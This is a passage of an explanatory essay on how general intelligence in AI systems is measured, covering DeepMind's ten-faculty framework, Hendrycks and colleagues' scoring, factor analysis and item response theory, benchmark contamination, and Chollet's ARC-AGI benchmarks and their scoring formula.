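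Burnell and colleagues want the tasks to include some that are easy for people but hard for AI systems, and some at the limits of human ability. The tasks should also vary in format, because a system may do well only in one format, such as multiple-choice questions. Researchers should report how uncertain each result is, because a task may be badly designed or measure the wrong ability, and an AI system may answer the same question differently each time.

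Under this framework, a system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten matches the cognitive abilities of at least half the sample. Most people would not score above the median on all ten themselves. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the real share would be larger, but still well under half.

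Burnell and colleagues present profiles of three hypothetical systems but score no real ones, because many of the necessary tests did not exist. They found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in the benchmarks for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Many of the useful benchmarks were also fully public, so they did not meet the framework's requirement for private questions.

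### What the Kaggle competition produced

Google DeepMind tried to fill the gaps with a public competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. Burnell and colleagues invited entrants to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition between 17 March and 16 April 2026. The prizes totaled $200,000, including four grand prizes of $25,000 each.

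The results came out on 1 June, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. One grand prize went to GAUGE, a benchmark by Eros GenAI that measures whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article also reports that users of the forum Hacker News accused another grand-prize winner of submitting AI-generated filler. It is an opinion piece that also recommends software-building products, and it cites only the forum discussion, so the accusation remains unproven.

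Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won one of the prizes for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by Turn Bench co-designer zxsimon, describes how models failed at the games. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, after which the farm may not be worth building. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, once spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

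This failure shows why a detailed list can be useful. Burnell and colleagues separate noticing an error from correcting it, and Haiku noticed its error but did not correct it. A tester who saw only the lost game might conclude that the model had not understood its position.

The other games are simplified Pokémon battles, in which the player must discover which creatures do well against which opponents. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model found an ideal match on its third turn but spent about ten more turns checking the alternatives. When the game then reversed the rules, the model failed to explore again. zxsimon attributes this to both weak working memory and inflexibility. Working memory and flexibility are both executive functions, but the game doesn't isolate a single ability, as a test under the DeepMind protocol should.

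The human comparison also included only five people, who found the games trivial, whereas Burnell and colleagues want a large, demographically representative sample. zxsimon acknowledges that Turn Bench does not closely resemble practical work and does not show that results stay stable when the prompt is reworded.

zxsimon also suggests a way to test metacognition through bets. A model can say it is 80% confident without using that estimate in its decisions, but a bet makes confidence affect the outcome. Suppose a correct answer wins $1, a wrong answer loses $3 and declining to answer costs nothing. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected gain from answering is

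p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. A model that wants to maximise its winnings should therefore answer only when it is more than 75% confident. If it regularly answers such questions and gets half of them right, it is overconfident. The inference assumes that the model really is trying to win as much as possible and does not mind risk.

Google announced another Kaggle competition in November. Kelly (2026) introduced it in *Humanity's First Exam*, alongside a 544-prompt test of language models' reliability, which is a narrower target than a profile of ten faculties.

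### The two lists compared

The frameworks both have ten headings, but the headings divide mental life differently.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Separate domain | Part of memory |
| Reading and writing | Separate domain | Split between perception and generation |
| Mathematics | Separate domain | Part of reasoning and problem solving |
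| Solving unfamiliar problems | Separate domain | Part of reasoning and problem solving |
| Working memory | Separate domain | Part of executive functions |
| Gaining and keeping new information | Long-term memory storage | Learning and memory, as two faculties |
| Retrieving stored information | Separate domain | Part of memory |
| Vision and hearing | Two domains | Part of perception |
| Making images and video | Three points within visual processing | Outside the current list |
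| Speed | Separate domain | Outside the list, but measured as well |
| Attention | No score of its own | Separate faculty |
| Metacognition | No score of its own | Separate faculty |
| Planning and adapting to new rules | Two points within reasoning | Part of executive functions |
| Social cognition | Two points for theory of mind, and parts of other items | Separate faculty |
| Controlling a body | Excluded | Part of generation |

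Including speed in a list of abilities can change a model's results. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 three of ten points for speed because it was slow or unable to respond in tasks such as reacting to an image or moving a mouse pointer. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed is important, since a self-driving car has to spot a hazard in time to avoid it, but they leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Running the same model on faster chips could therefore raise its score in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework without changing its cognitive profile in Burnell and colleagues' framework.

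Removing speed would barely affect GPT-5's total, which would become 54 points out of 90, or 60%. Adding speed to the DeepMind list as an eleventh faculty could have a much larger effect. Burnell and colleagues require a system to match people on every faculty, so a system slower than people would fail however well it did on the other ten.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out metacognition, which affects how they diagnose errors. Their closest item is a hallucination test, which they place under memory retrieval. If a chatbot invents a date, they record a failure to retrieve facts accurately. Burnell and colleagues can distinguish between a chatbot that stored the wrong date and one that had no date stored and failed to recognise that it was guessing. More accurate training data might fix the first problem, while the second requires the chatbot to better recognise its own limits. The hallucination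 test also can't show whether a system notices a mistake halfway through a long task.

Hendrycks and colleagues say their list covers social intelligence under several headings. Common-sense questions test whether a system understands how people would feel, and captioning images can require it to recognise facial expressions. Two points are for *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know or want. One question asks whether a shopper would know that a sealed can of crisps has gone mouldy. GPT-5 got both points for theory of mind, so its score gives little sign of a social weakness.

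Burnell and colleagues would also test cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. A system might answer every question about mouldy crisps correctly and still negotiate poorly, and only tests based on their list would show this. They note that persuasion and deception could be harmful. They treat what a system can do and what it tends to do as separate questions, so testing for these abilities does not mean that a system should use them.

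The lists also classify memory failures differently. On the DeepMind list, by Burnell and colleagues, a system that never takes in a new fact has a learning problem, and one that takes it in but later loses it has a memory problem. Hendrycks and colleagues would give both systems a low score for long-term memory storage. The DeepMind list is more informative here because it separates the two failures, although Burnell and colleagues admit that learning and memory may be hard to separate in practice.

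### Whether a human list suits machines

A list of human abilities might penalise machines for lacking abilities they do not need. A blind adult would lose most of the ten points that Hendrycks and colleagues give for visual processing, as well as the four for visual working memory, but nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. A text-only AI system could lose the same points, and it is not obvious that the loss should count more heavily against it.

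Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they are measuring whether a system has the full range of abilities of a well-educated adult, which is a stricter requirement than having some form of general intelligence. By that standard, a lack of sight is a gap. This reply defends the score as a measure of similarity to a capable human, but it does not show that a system needs to see, or to judge a rhythm, to be generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues accept more of the objection. They think some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out not to matter for artificial systems, and they say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

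A list of human abilities can also omit abilities that only machines have. Some AI systems perceive their surroundings through LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Language models take in text as numerical codes for words and parts of words, whereas people have to see it, hear it or feel it as braille. Burnell and colleagues have added direct text perception to their list, and require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They leave LiDAR and direct image generation for later versions.

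Hendrycks and colleagues score image generation, and GPT-5 earned two of the three points. They acknowledge that people often need tools to put a complicated mental picture on paper, but they include the task because they regard turning abstract ideas into new images as a critical part of general intelligence today. Their list therefore tests more than what a person can do unaided, and it depends on judgment as well as on a century of test data.

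Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point. They expect a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties to prevent a system from doing some real tasks that most people can do. A system that cannot plan, for instance, would probably struggle with a job with many steps. They acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate these links in AI systems. As zxsimon points out, decades of research connect people's test results with their success at work, but little comparable evidence exists for language models.

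## Inferring abilities from test scores

A list of human abilities fits AI systems only if their skills divide up as people's do. Researchers can use psychometrics to check this, by seeing which test scores rise and fall together across many AI systems. If the systems that read well are always the ones that know a lot, reading and knowledge may be a single ability in these systems, even if they are separate in people.

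### Factor analysis step by step

Suppose five language models take four tests and get these invented scores out of 100.

| Model | Vocabulary | History | Algebra | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 70 | 65 | 70 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 60 | 50 |

The analyst first calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means the scores on two tests fall exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. Here vocabulary and history correlate at 0.9, and so do algebra and puzzles. The other four pairs correlate at 0.5 or 0.6. All six correlations are positive, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern a *positive manifold*.

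The next step is to look for a few unobserved quantities, or *latent factors*, that could produce these correlations. With scores and factors in standard units, the basic equation is

score = loading × factor + error

The *loading* is how strongly a test reflects the factor. The error covers whatever is peculiar to one test, such as confusing wording. This example needs only two factors, a verbal one for vocabulary and history and a mathematical one for algebra and puzzles. If each test has a loading of 0.95 on its own factor, the correlation within each pair is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If the two factors correlate at 0.61, a verbal test and a mathematical test should correlate at 0.95 × 0.61 × 0.95, or about 0.55, which is the average of the other four correlations.

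Because the two factors are correlated, the analyst could add a general factor above them. The table therefore fits both "two related abilities" and "one general ability with two branches". A simpler technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted average of the tests that captures the most variation. That average captures 75% here, which might suggest a single ability to someone who had not seen the table.

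In real studies, analysts often choose the number of factors by comparing the data with random numbers and keeping only factors that are larger than chance would produce. They also need far more than five models. Analysts name each factor themselves by judging what the tests with high loadings on it have in common.

### Item response theory

Factor analysis usually starts from whole test scores. Item response theory (IRT), which researchers developed for educational testing, starts from single questions. Its standard formula gives the chance of a correct answer:

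P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The *discrimination*, *a*, is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones.

If a question has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5, a model with an ability of 0 has an 18% chance of answering correctly, a model at 1 has 50%, and a model at 2 has 82%. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances for the models at 0 and 2 would be 38% and 62%, so their answers would be much weaker evidence of which was better. Multiple-choice questions need a correction for guessing. With four options, the weakest model's chance on the original question rises from 18% to 39%.

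An analyst estimates *θ*, *a* and *b* by finding the values that best fit the answers. The analyst can then compare test-takers who answered different questions, provided the questions overlap enough to link them. The basic formula assumes one ability. In *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, Briggs warns that if a test draws on several, this assumption can distort the estimates for questions and people. Multidimensional IRT instead estimates several abilities for each test-taker.

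### How many abilities the studies find

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found that three factors together explained 82% of the variation in scores, and named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. Ryan Burnell later led the DeepMind paper on ten faculties.

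Training also affected the three factors differently. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which is a reason to treat the two as separate. But 29 models is a small sample, and the three-factor solution fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second statistical method, better suited to small samples, gave much the same three groups.

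Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started instead from CHC theory, which describes human cognitive abilities. They chose 12 tests to represent four of these abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. After removing near-copies, they kept 591 of the 3,862 models on a public leaderboard. The human structure did not fit the models' scores, and the calculation gave two of the four abilities negative leftover variation, which is impossible.

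A statistical model with one general factor behind all 12 tests and a weaker factor for reading and knowledge combined fit the scores acceptably. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variation, compared with 40–50% in people. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45–0.50 in people.

The human structure may have failed partly because the tests did not fit the abilities they were assigned to. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, was supposed to measure fluid reasoning. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the two other fluid reasoning tests, but at 0.95 with a reading test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues had listed the same benchmark under domain knowledge. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this assignment of tests to human abilities than against every possible assignment.

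Epoch AI's work also points to one large factor. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation among 17 benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank in another category almost as well as in the same category. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a second of borderline significance, named after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that score high on the second component are good at agentic tasks, in which they act over many steps, but poor at vision and mathematics.

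The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the large component into a single number for each model. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which applied the IRT formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and the formula makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a discrimination of 2, the formula predicts a score of 50% for GPT-5 and 11% for GPT-4.

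Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, but they chose to use one for simplicity. It accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, on a logarithmic scale. However, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A company choosing a model to read maps would want to know about this difference, which it couldn't learn from the single number alone.

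*BenchMIRT* (September 2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, applied multidimensional IRT to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without using information about what each benchmark was for, the analysis found two dimensions, general reasoning and safety, which mostly meant refusing harmful requests. The split makes sense because a very capable model may still help with a phishing email. But ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, and Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix could produce different dimensions.

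These factors only partly resemble human ones. AI systems' scores on different tests correlate positively, as people's do, and one study found separate factors for reasoning and comprehension. Reading and knowledge merged in AI systems, and they are also closely related in people. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two correlated at 0.91. But CHC theory has no factor for predicting the next word or refusing harmful requests, and no study has recovered anything close to the theory's full set of broad abilities from AI scores.

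### What a general factor might be

If children aged four to sixteen were tested on reading, arithmetic and the long jump, the scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. The correlations would not show that reading and jumping draw on one mental ability. Collections of AI models mix sizes and release dates as this group mixes ages. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmark scores.

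In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tested this explanation on 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Models with more parameters, the adjustable values in a network, tended to score higher on this factor. Kearns concludes that it is a proxy for model size, and that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is too.

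Size clearly matters, but Kearns's figures suggest it is only part of the explanation. If size were all that two tasks had in common, their correlation would be roughly the product of their separate correlations with size. In Kearns's data, size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in individual tasks, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.35 to 0.72. The product of two such correlations is at most about 0.52, but the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average was still 0.48, about the level found in people.

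When Kearns replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, the dominant factor gave way to three sizeable ones, which accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation. Adding size to the analysis barely changed the shares, which were then 41%, 36% and 14%. The apparent number of abilities therefore depended heavily on the shape of the curve.

The number of parameters is also an incomplete measure of what goes into a model. Two models of the same size may have been trained with very different amounts of text and computing power. The correlation of 0.48 could still reflect training compute, data quality or both. Ilić and Gignac did not have this information for enough of their models to test that possibility either.

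The general factor would be real even if size and compute fully explained it. A model that improves at nearly everything with extra training is generally better, just as older children are generally more capable than younger ones. But the factor can't show that one mental process inside the model produces all the gains. Reading and algebra could improve separately because the same training run contained plenty of both.

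Any such result depends on which systems and tests the researchers include. If they include only the best models from a single month, size and age vary little, so smaller specialisms such as Claude's may stand out. Adding tests of drawing or negotiation could reveal a factor that text benchmarks miss. The *ADELE technical blog*, which compares the conflicting results, points out that psychologists took decades to assemble tests covering most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different set.

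Factor analysis also relies on differences between systems, so it cannot detect an ability that all of them lack, however important that ability is. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage. If every system in a sample scored zero on a test of this ability, the scores could not correlate with anything, and the analysis would show no memory factor.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measured each model's abilities without comparing it with other models. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more", to rate how much a question demands of abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other minds. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, after they had checked a sample of its ratings against those of five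 people. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding a new model to the study would not change that figure, but could change every result of a factor analysis.

Across 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, quantitative reasoning, and questions about what other people believe, although the last finding rests on only about 300 questions. The ratings could also predict whether a model would get a particular question right. The researchers scored these predictions on how well they separated questions a model answered correctly from those it did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions scored 0.84 on familiar benchmarks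 and 0.75 on benchmarks left out of the training data.

This method no longer uses test scores to determine how many abilities there are. Zhou and colleagues chose the 18 scales themselves, drawing on psychology and on research into animals and AI, and some of the scales correlate closely. Their evidence shows that the scales are useful for prediction, but not that an AI system has 18 separate abilities.

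### Whether a test means the same thing for people and machines

Comparing an AI system's score with a person's requires *measurement invariance*, which means that the score reflects the same ability in the same way in both groups. In the equation for factor analysis, with a term for the starting level, this becomes

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept and the loading should be the same for people and AI systems. If the intercept differs, one group scores higher at the same level of ability. If the loading differs, the same gain in ability raises one group's scores more than the other's.

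Digit span shows how both can fail. An examiner reads out a list of digits, and the person repeats it from memory. Most adults manage about seven. People with longer spans tend to do better at reasoning, probably because both tasks need working memory. Suppose that in a sample of adults the best prediction is

reasoning score = 50 + 2 × (span − 7)

The predicted score would be 54 out of 100 for a person who remembers nine digits and 2,036 for a language model that correctly repeats 1,000 digits.

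The prediction fails because the model's context window still holds the digits when it answers, so it can copy them, much as a person could read them from a sheet of paper. For the model, the test has a far higher intercept, and the test's loading on working memory may be close to zero. If every model repeats the longest list perfectly, their scores are identical and cannot predict which one reasons best. A tester could lengthen the lists until some models fail, but the results might then mainly reflect how much text each developer designed its model to accept, and a weak model with a long context window could beat a strong one with a short window.

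Ilić and Gignac suggest that context windows could serve as a rough proxy for short-term memory, but this example is a reason for caution. Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that "working memory" and "processing speed" are not very informative concepts for AI systems.

A better test would require the model to change information as well as keep it. In a task called "tracking shuffled objects", several people swap items repeatedly, and the model must say who ends up with what. The model can still see all the swaps, but copying them does not give the answer. In Kearns's analysis, this task belonged to a factor that was strong mostly in the largest models. The working-memory tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, such as answering questions about a long film, are also harder to pass by copying, so the objection to digit span applies less to them.

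To check for invariance, researchers would give the same questions to many people and many AI systems, then test whether one set of loadings and intercepts fits both groups. They could also match people and systems with equal total scores and look for questions that one group gets wrong much more often. None of the factor studies above ran either check, because none analysed people's scores together with those of AI systems.

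Human tests can still provide useful comparisons. *PATCH Psychometrics AssisTed benChMarking of Large Language Models* (2024) uses IRT to compare several models with 56 human populations on eighth-grade mathematics. The results differed from those of ordinary benchmarking, which suggests that the scoring method matters. But placing people and models on one scale is fair only if the questions work the same way for both. Long multiplication, for example, might be easy for a child who has learned the method but hard for a model that handles algebra well.

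### Validity and contamination

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what its designers intended. Kearns explains two traditional checks. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. If scores on a mathematics benchmark predict history scores as well as they predict scores on other mathematics tests, they are not evidence of a distinct mathematical ability.

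Many benchmarks do badly on such checks. Ai2 found that scores on BBQ, a social bias test that researchers usually group with safety benchmarks, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning but hardly at all with safety. One question involves a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber. A model must keep track of who did what, so a wrong answer may come from confusion rather than prejudice. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also relied heavily on several other abilities. Combining such scores into a total for "reasoning" or "safety" therefore mixes different things.

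Kearns cites studies in which just rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted models' scores considerably. A person who could solve an addition problem about Anna but not the same problem about Maria would not get credit for understanding addition.

Validity also suffers from *contamination*, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Contamination makes hard questions easier for some models, so the IRT formula overestimates their ability. It could also produce a false factor. If some developers' training data contained the answers to three unrelated benchmarks, their models would do well on all three, and the benchmarks would appear to measure a common ability.

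Zhou and colleagues address this with a scale for *atypicality*, or how unlikely a question is to have appeared in books, tests or websites. A model that does well on common questions and badly on unusual ones with the same demands is probably relying on familiarity. This comparison does not require access to the training data, which companies rarely publish. But a rater can only estimate how common a question is, and an unusual question may be harder for other reasons.

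Kearns argues for estimating abilities from large collections of scores because the faults of individual tests partly cancel out when researchers combine many of them. This works for unrelated faults, such as a wrong answer key in one benchmark and an ambiguous question in another. It works less well for contamination, because the same web pages may contain the answers to several benchmarks, and several developers may have trained models on those pages.

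A stronger defence of these estimates is that they can predict results. When models' results on some questions were withheld, Ai2's method predicted 79% of them correctly, compared with 70% for a simpler method based on the models' average scores. The estimates therefore contain some information, although a model that had memorised part of a benchmark might also be predictable on the rest of it. Results on new problems are better evidence against memorisation. For example, the internal OpenAI model that solved ten open mathematical problems in August 2026 could not have copied the solutions, because they did not yet exist.

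Having learned a great deal is different from being intelligent. Ilić and Gignac discuss a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Detterman proposed giving a computer a new set of IQ tests. At the easier of two levels, its makers could add data and programs to suit the tests. At the harder level, it would have to organise the information itself, using only the programs it already had.

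Ilić and Gignac think language models have met the harder standard to some extent, because developers know not to train models on the tests. But Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor represents intelligence or achievement, meaning skill gained through extensive training. Final scores alone cannot show which it represents, because two models with identical scores may have needed very different amounts of training to reach them.

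## Judging AI by how efficiently it learns

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, regards skill as a product of intelligence and therefore a poor measure of it. If two models had the same score, he would call the one that needed less training more intelligent. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building a road to somewhere new.

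### Universal intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg, who had given AGI its name a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for the intelligence of any agent, whether person, animal or program. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- *π* is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing each action from what it has seen and done so far.
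- *μ* is an environment, such as a maze or a game, that answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each limited to 1.
- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K(μ)* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. This length is called Kolmogorov complexity.
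- *2^(−K(μ))* is the weight of the environment in the total, so simpler environments count for more.

An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. The agent has to learn by acting which environment it is in, so a slow learner usually collects less reward.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because the sum is infinite and no program can compute K for every environment. K also depends on the choice of programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this choice can change an agent's score so much that the measure is "entirely subjective".

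Chollet is instead concerned that the formula counts reward regardless of what the agent knew at the start. An agent with the right behaviour built in could score as well as one that worked it out. The formula also ignores how much computing power an agent uses. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no real computer could run.

### Skill relative to what went into it

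In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that developers can "buy" any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His measure therefore divides by both. For a single task, a simplified version is

intelligence = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the share of the solution that the system already has when it starts the task. *Experience* is the share it gets from new information while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share missing from the simplest solution to the training examples. If a test only repeats the training examples, its generalisation difficulty is zero and a perfect score on it adds nothing. The full formula averages over many tasks and ways of training, and gives more weight to higher skill and more valuable tasks.

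Suppose two systems learn to play a new card game equally well, so someone who only watched them play would rate them the same. The game has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first system starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The second has priors of 0.6 because its makers built in most of the strategy. It also needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

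Chollet also dropped Legg and Hutter's aim of covering every possible environment. He thought a useful test had to stay within the range of tasks people can do and compare systems that start with similar knowledge. His formal definitions use the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's do, so nobody can calculate his score exactly either.

### Adapting with limited resources

Chollet's formula still does not account for computing time. Since the 1990s, Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, has defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite memory and processing power, must respond before it has considered everything, and must accept tasks that its makers did not foresee. AIXI does not meet this definition because it never has to work within limited resources.

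Michael Timothy Bennett reached a similar definition in a 2025 survey of AGI research, in which he identified AI systems' data and energy needs as the main bottlenecks. He described AGI as an "artificial scientist" that would have to decide what to investigate, learn what causes what and use the results. This is a demanding standard, since most people are not scientists. The OpenAI model that solved ten open mathematical problems did part of a scientist's job, but mathematicians had already chosen and stated the problems.

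Of these definitions, only Chollet's led to a widely used test.

### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet released the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1 with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles follow the formula by limiting experience to a few examples and requiring generalisation through a different rule for each puzzle. To keep priors similar, they need only *core knowledge*, which people acquire very early, such as the idea that objects persist.

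Progress was slow at first. According to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best contest entry reached 53.5% in 2024, and later that year OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, did much better. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. That year's winning entry scored 24%. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

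ARC Prize believes that developers have trained models, deliberately or not, on puzzles similar to those in its benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think once used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt included neither the numbering nor the benchmark's name. A developer can have a model generate millions of such puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Chollet distinguishes skill gained through this much training from the ability to learn efficiently.

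ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The *ARC-AGI-3* report names four abilities that the games test:

- *exploration*, such as pressing a key to see what moves;
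- *modelling*, or working out rules that predict what will happen next;
- *goal-setting*, or deciding what would count as winning;
- *planning and execution*, which includes changing course when a move has an unexpected result.

The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys. Except on the easy opening levels, the designers wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Of the games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should help only a little.

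To set the human baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play in a San Francisco test centre. About ten people tried each game, all for the first time, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished it, and its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another.

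### How the scoring works

The score for a level compares the number of actions a system takes, *a*, with the human baseline, *h*:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline to finish a level scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many would score 4%. ARC Prize stops the system at five times the baseline, and an unfinished level scores zero.

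The technical report prints this formula with the 1.15 limit applied before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32. But the report's text and ARC Prize's online documentation both give the maximum as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), a paper that used the official scoring program, also applies the limit after squaring.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a game has six levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. A system that takes 18 actions on each of the first five levels gets the maximum of 1.15 for each. If it then takes 40 on the last, its score for the game is

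(15 × 1.15 + 6 × 0.25) / 21 = 89%

The same slip on level 1 would not lower the system's score, because extra credit from the other levels would make up for it. A system that never finished the last level could score at most 15/21, or 71%. The final score is the average over all the games.

At launch, the human baseline was the second-best player on each level, and the maximum level score was 100%. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the maximum to 115% on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), which lists no later change. ARC Prize explained that one lucky choice could decide the second-best result, and that a single poor level could spoil an otherwise excellent game. It said the changes affected scores by about half a percentage point. But AI systems were then scoring below 1%, so this figure is weak evidence of how the old rule would affect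 a near-perfect score.

### Astra needs fewer actions than people

The best AI system scored 0.5% in the April report. In July, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and OpenAI reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score in September, but only in the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. There, at its maximum reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

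ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even a system that solved a game might need much more trial and error than a person. This is still true of programs that try moves blindly. But ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

The benchmark score does not show the full size of Astra's advantage. A system gets the maximum score on a level by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so using half as many earns nothing extra. A forum commenter, momom2, argued that this scoring prevents the benchmark from measuring superhuman performance. The separate comparison of action counts is more informative.

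Other companies' models have since caught up. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. These figures also depend on the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 scores only 70.3% in the harness that carries forward just the model's own notes. Fable 5.2 leads in that harness with 81.2%.

Smaller models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Solving grid puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can learn an unfamiliar game. Developers may also have trained small models on many more puzzles than games.

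### What a count of actions leaves out

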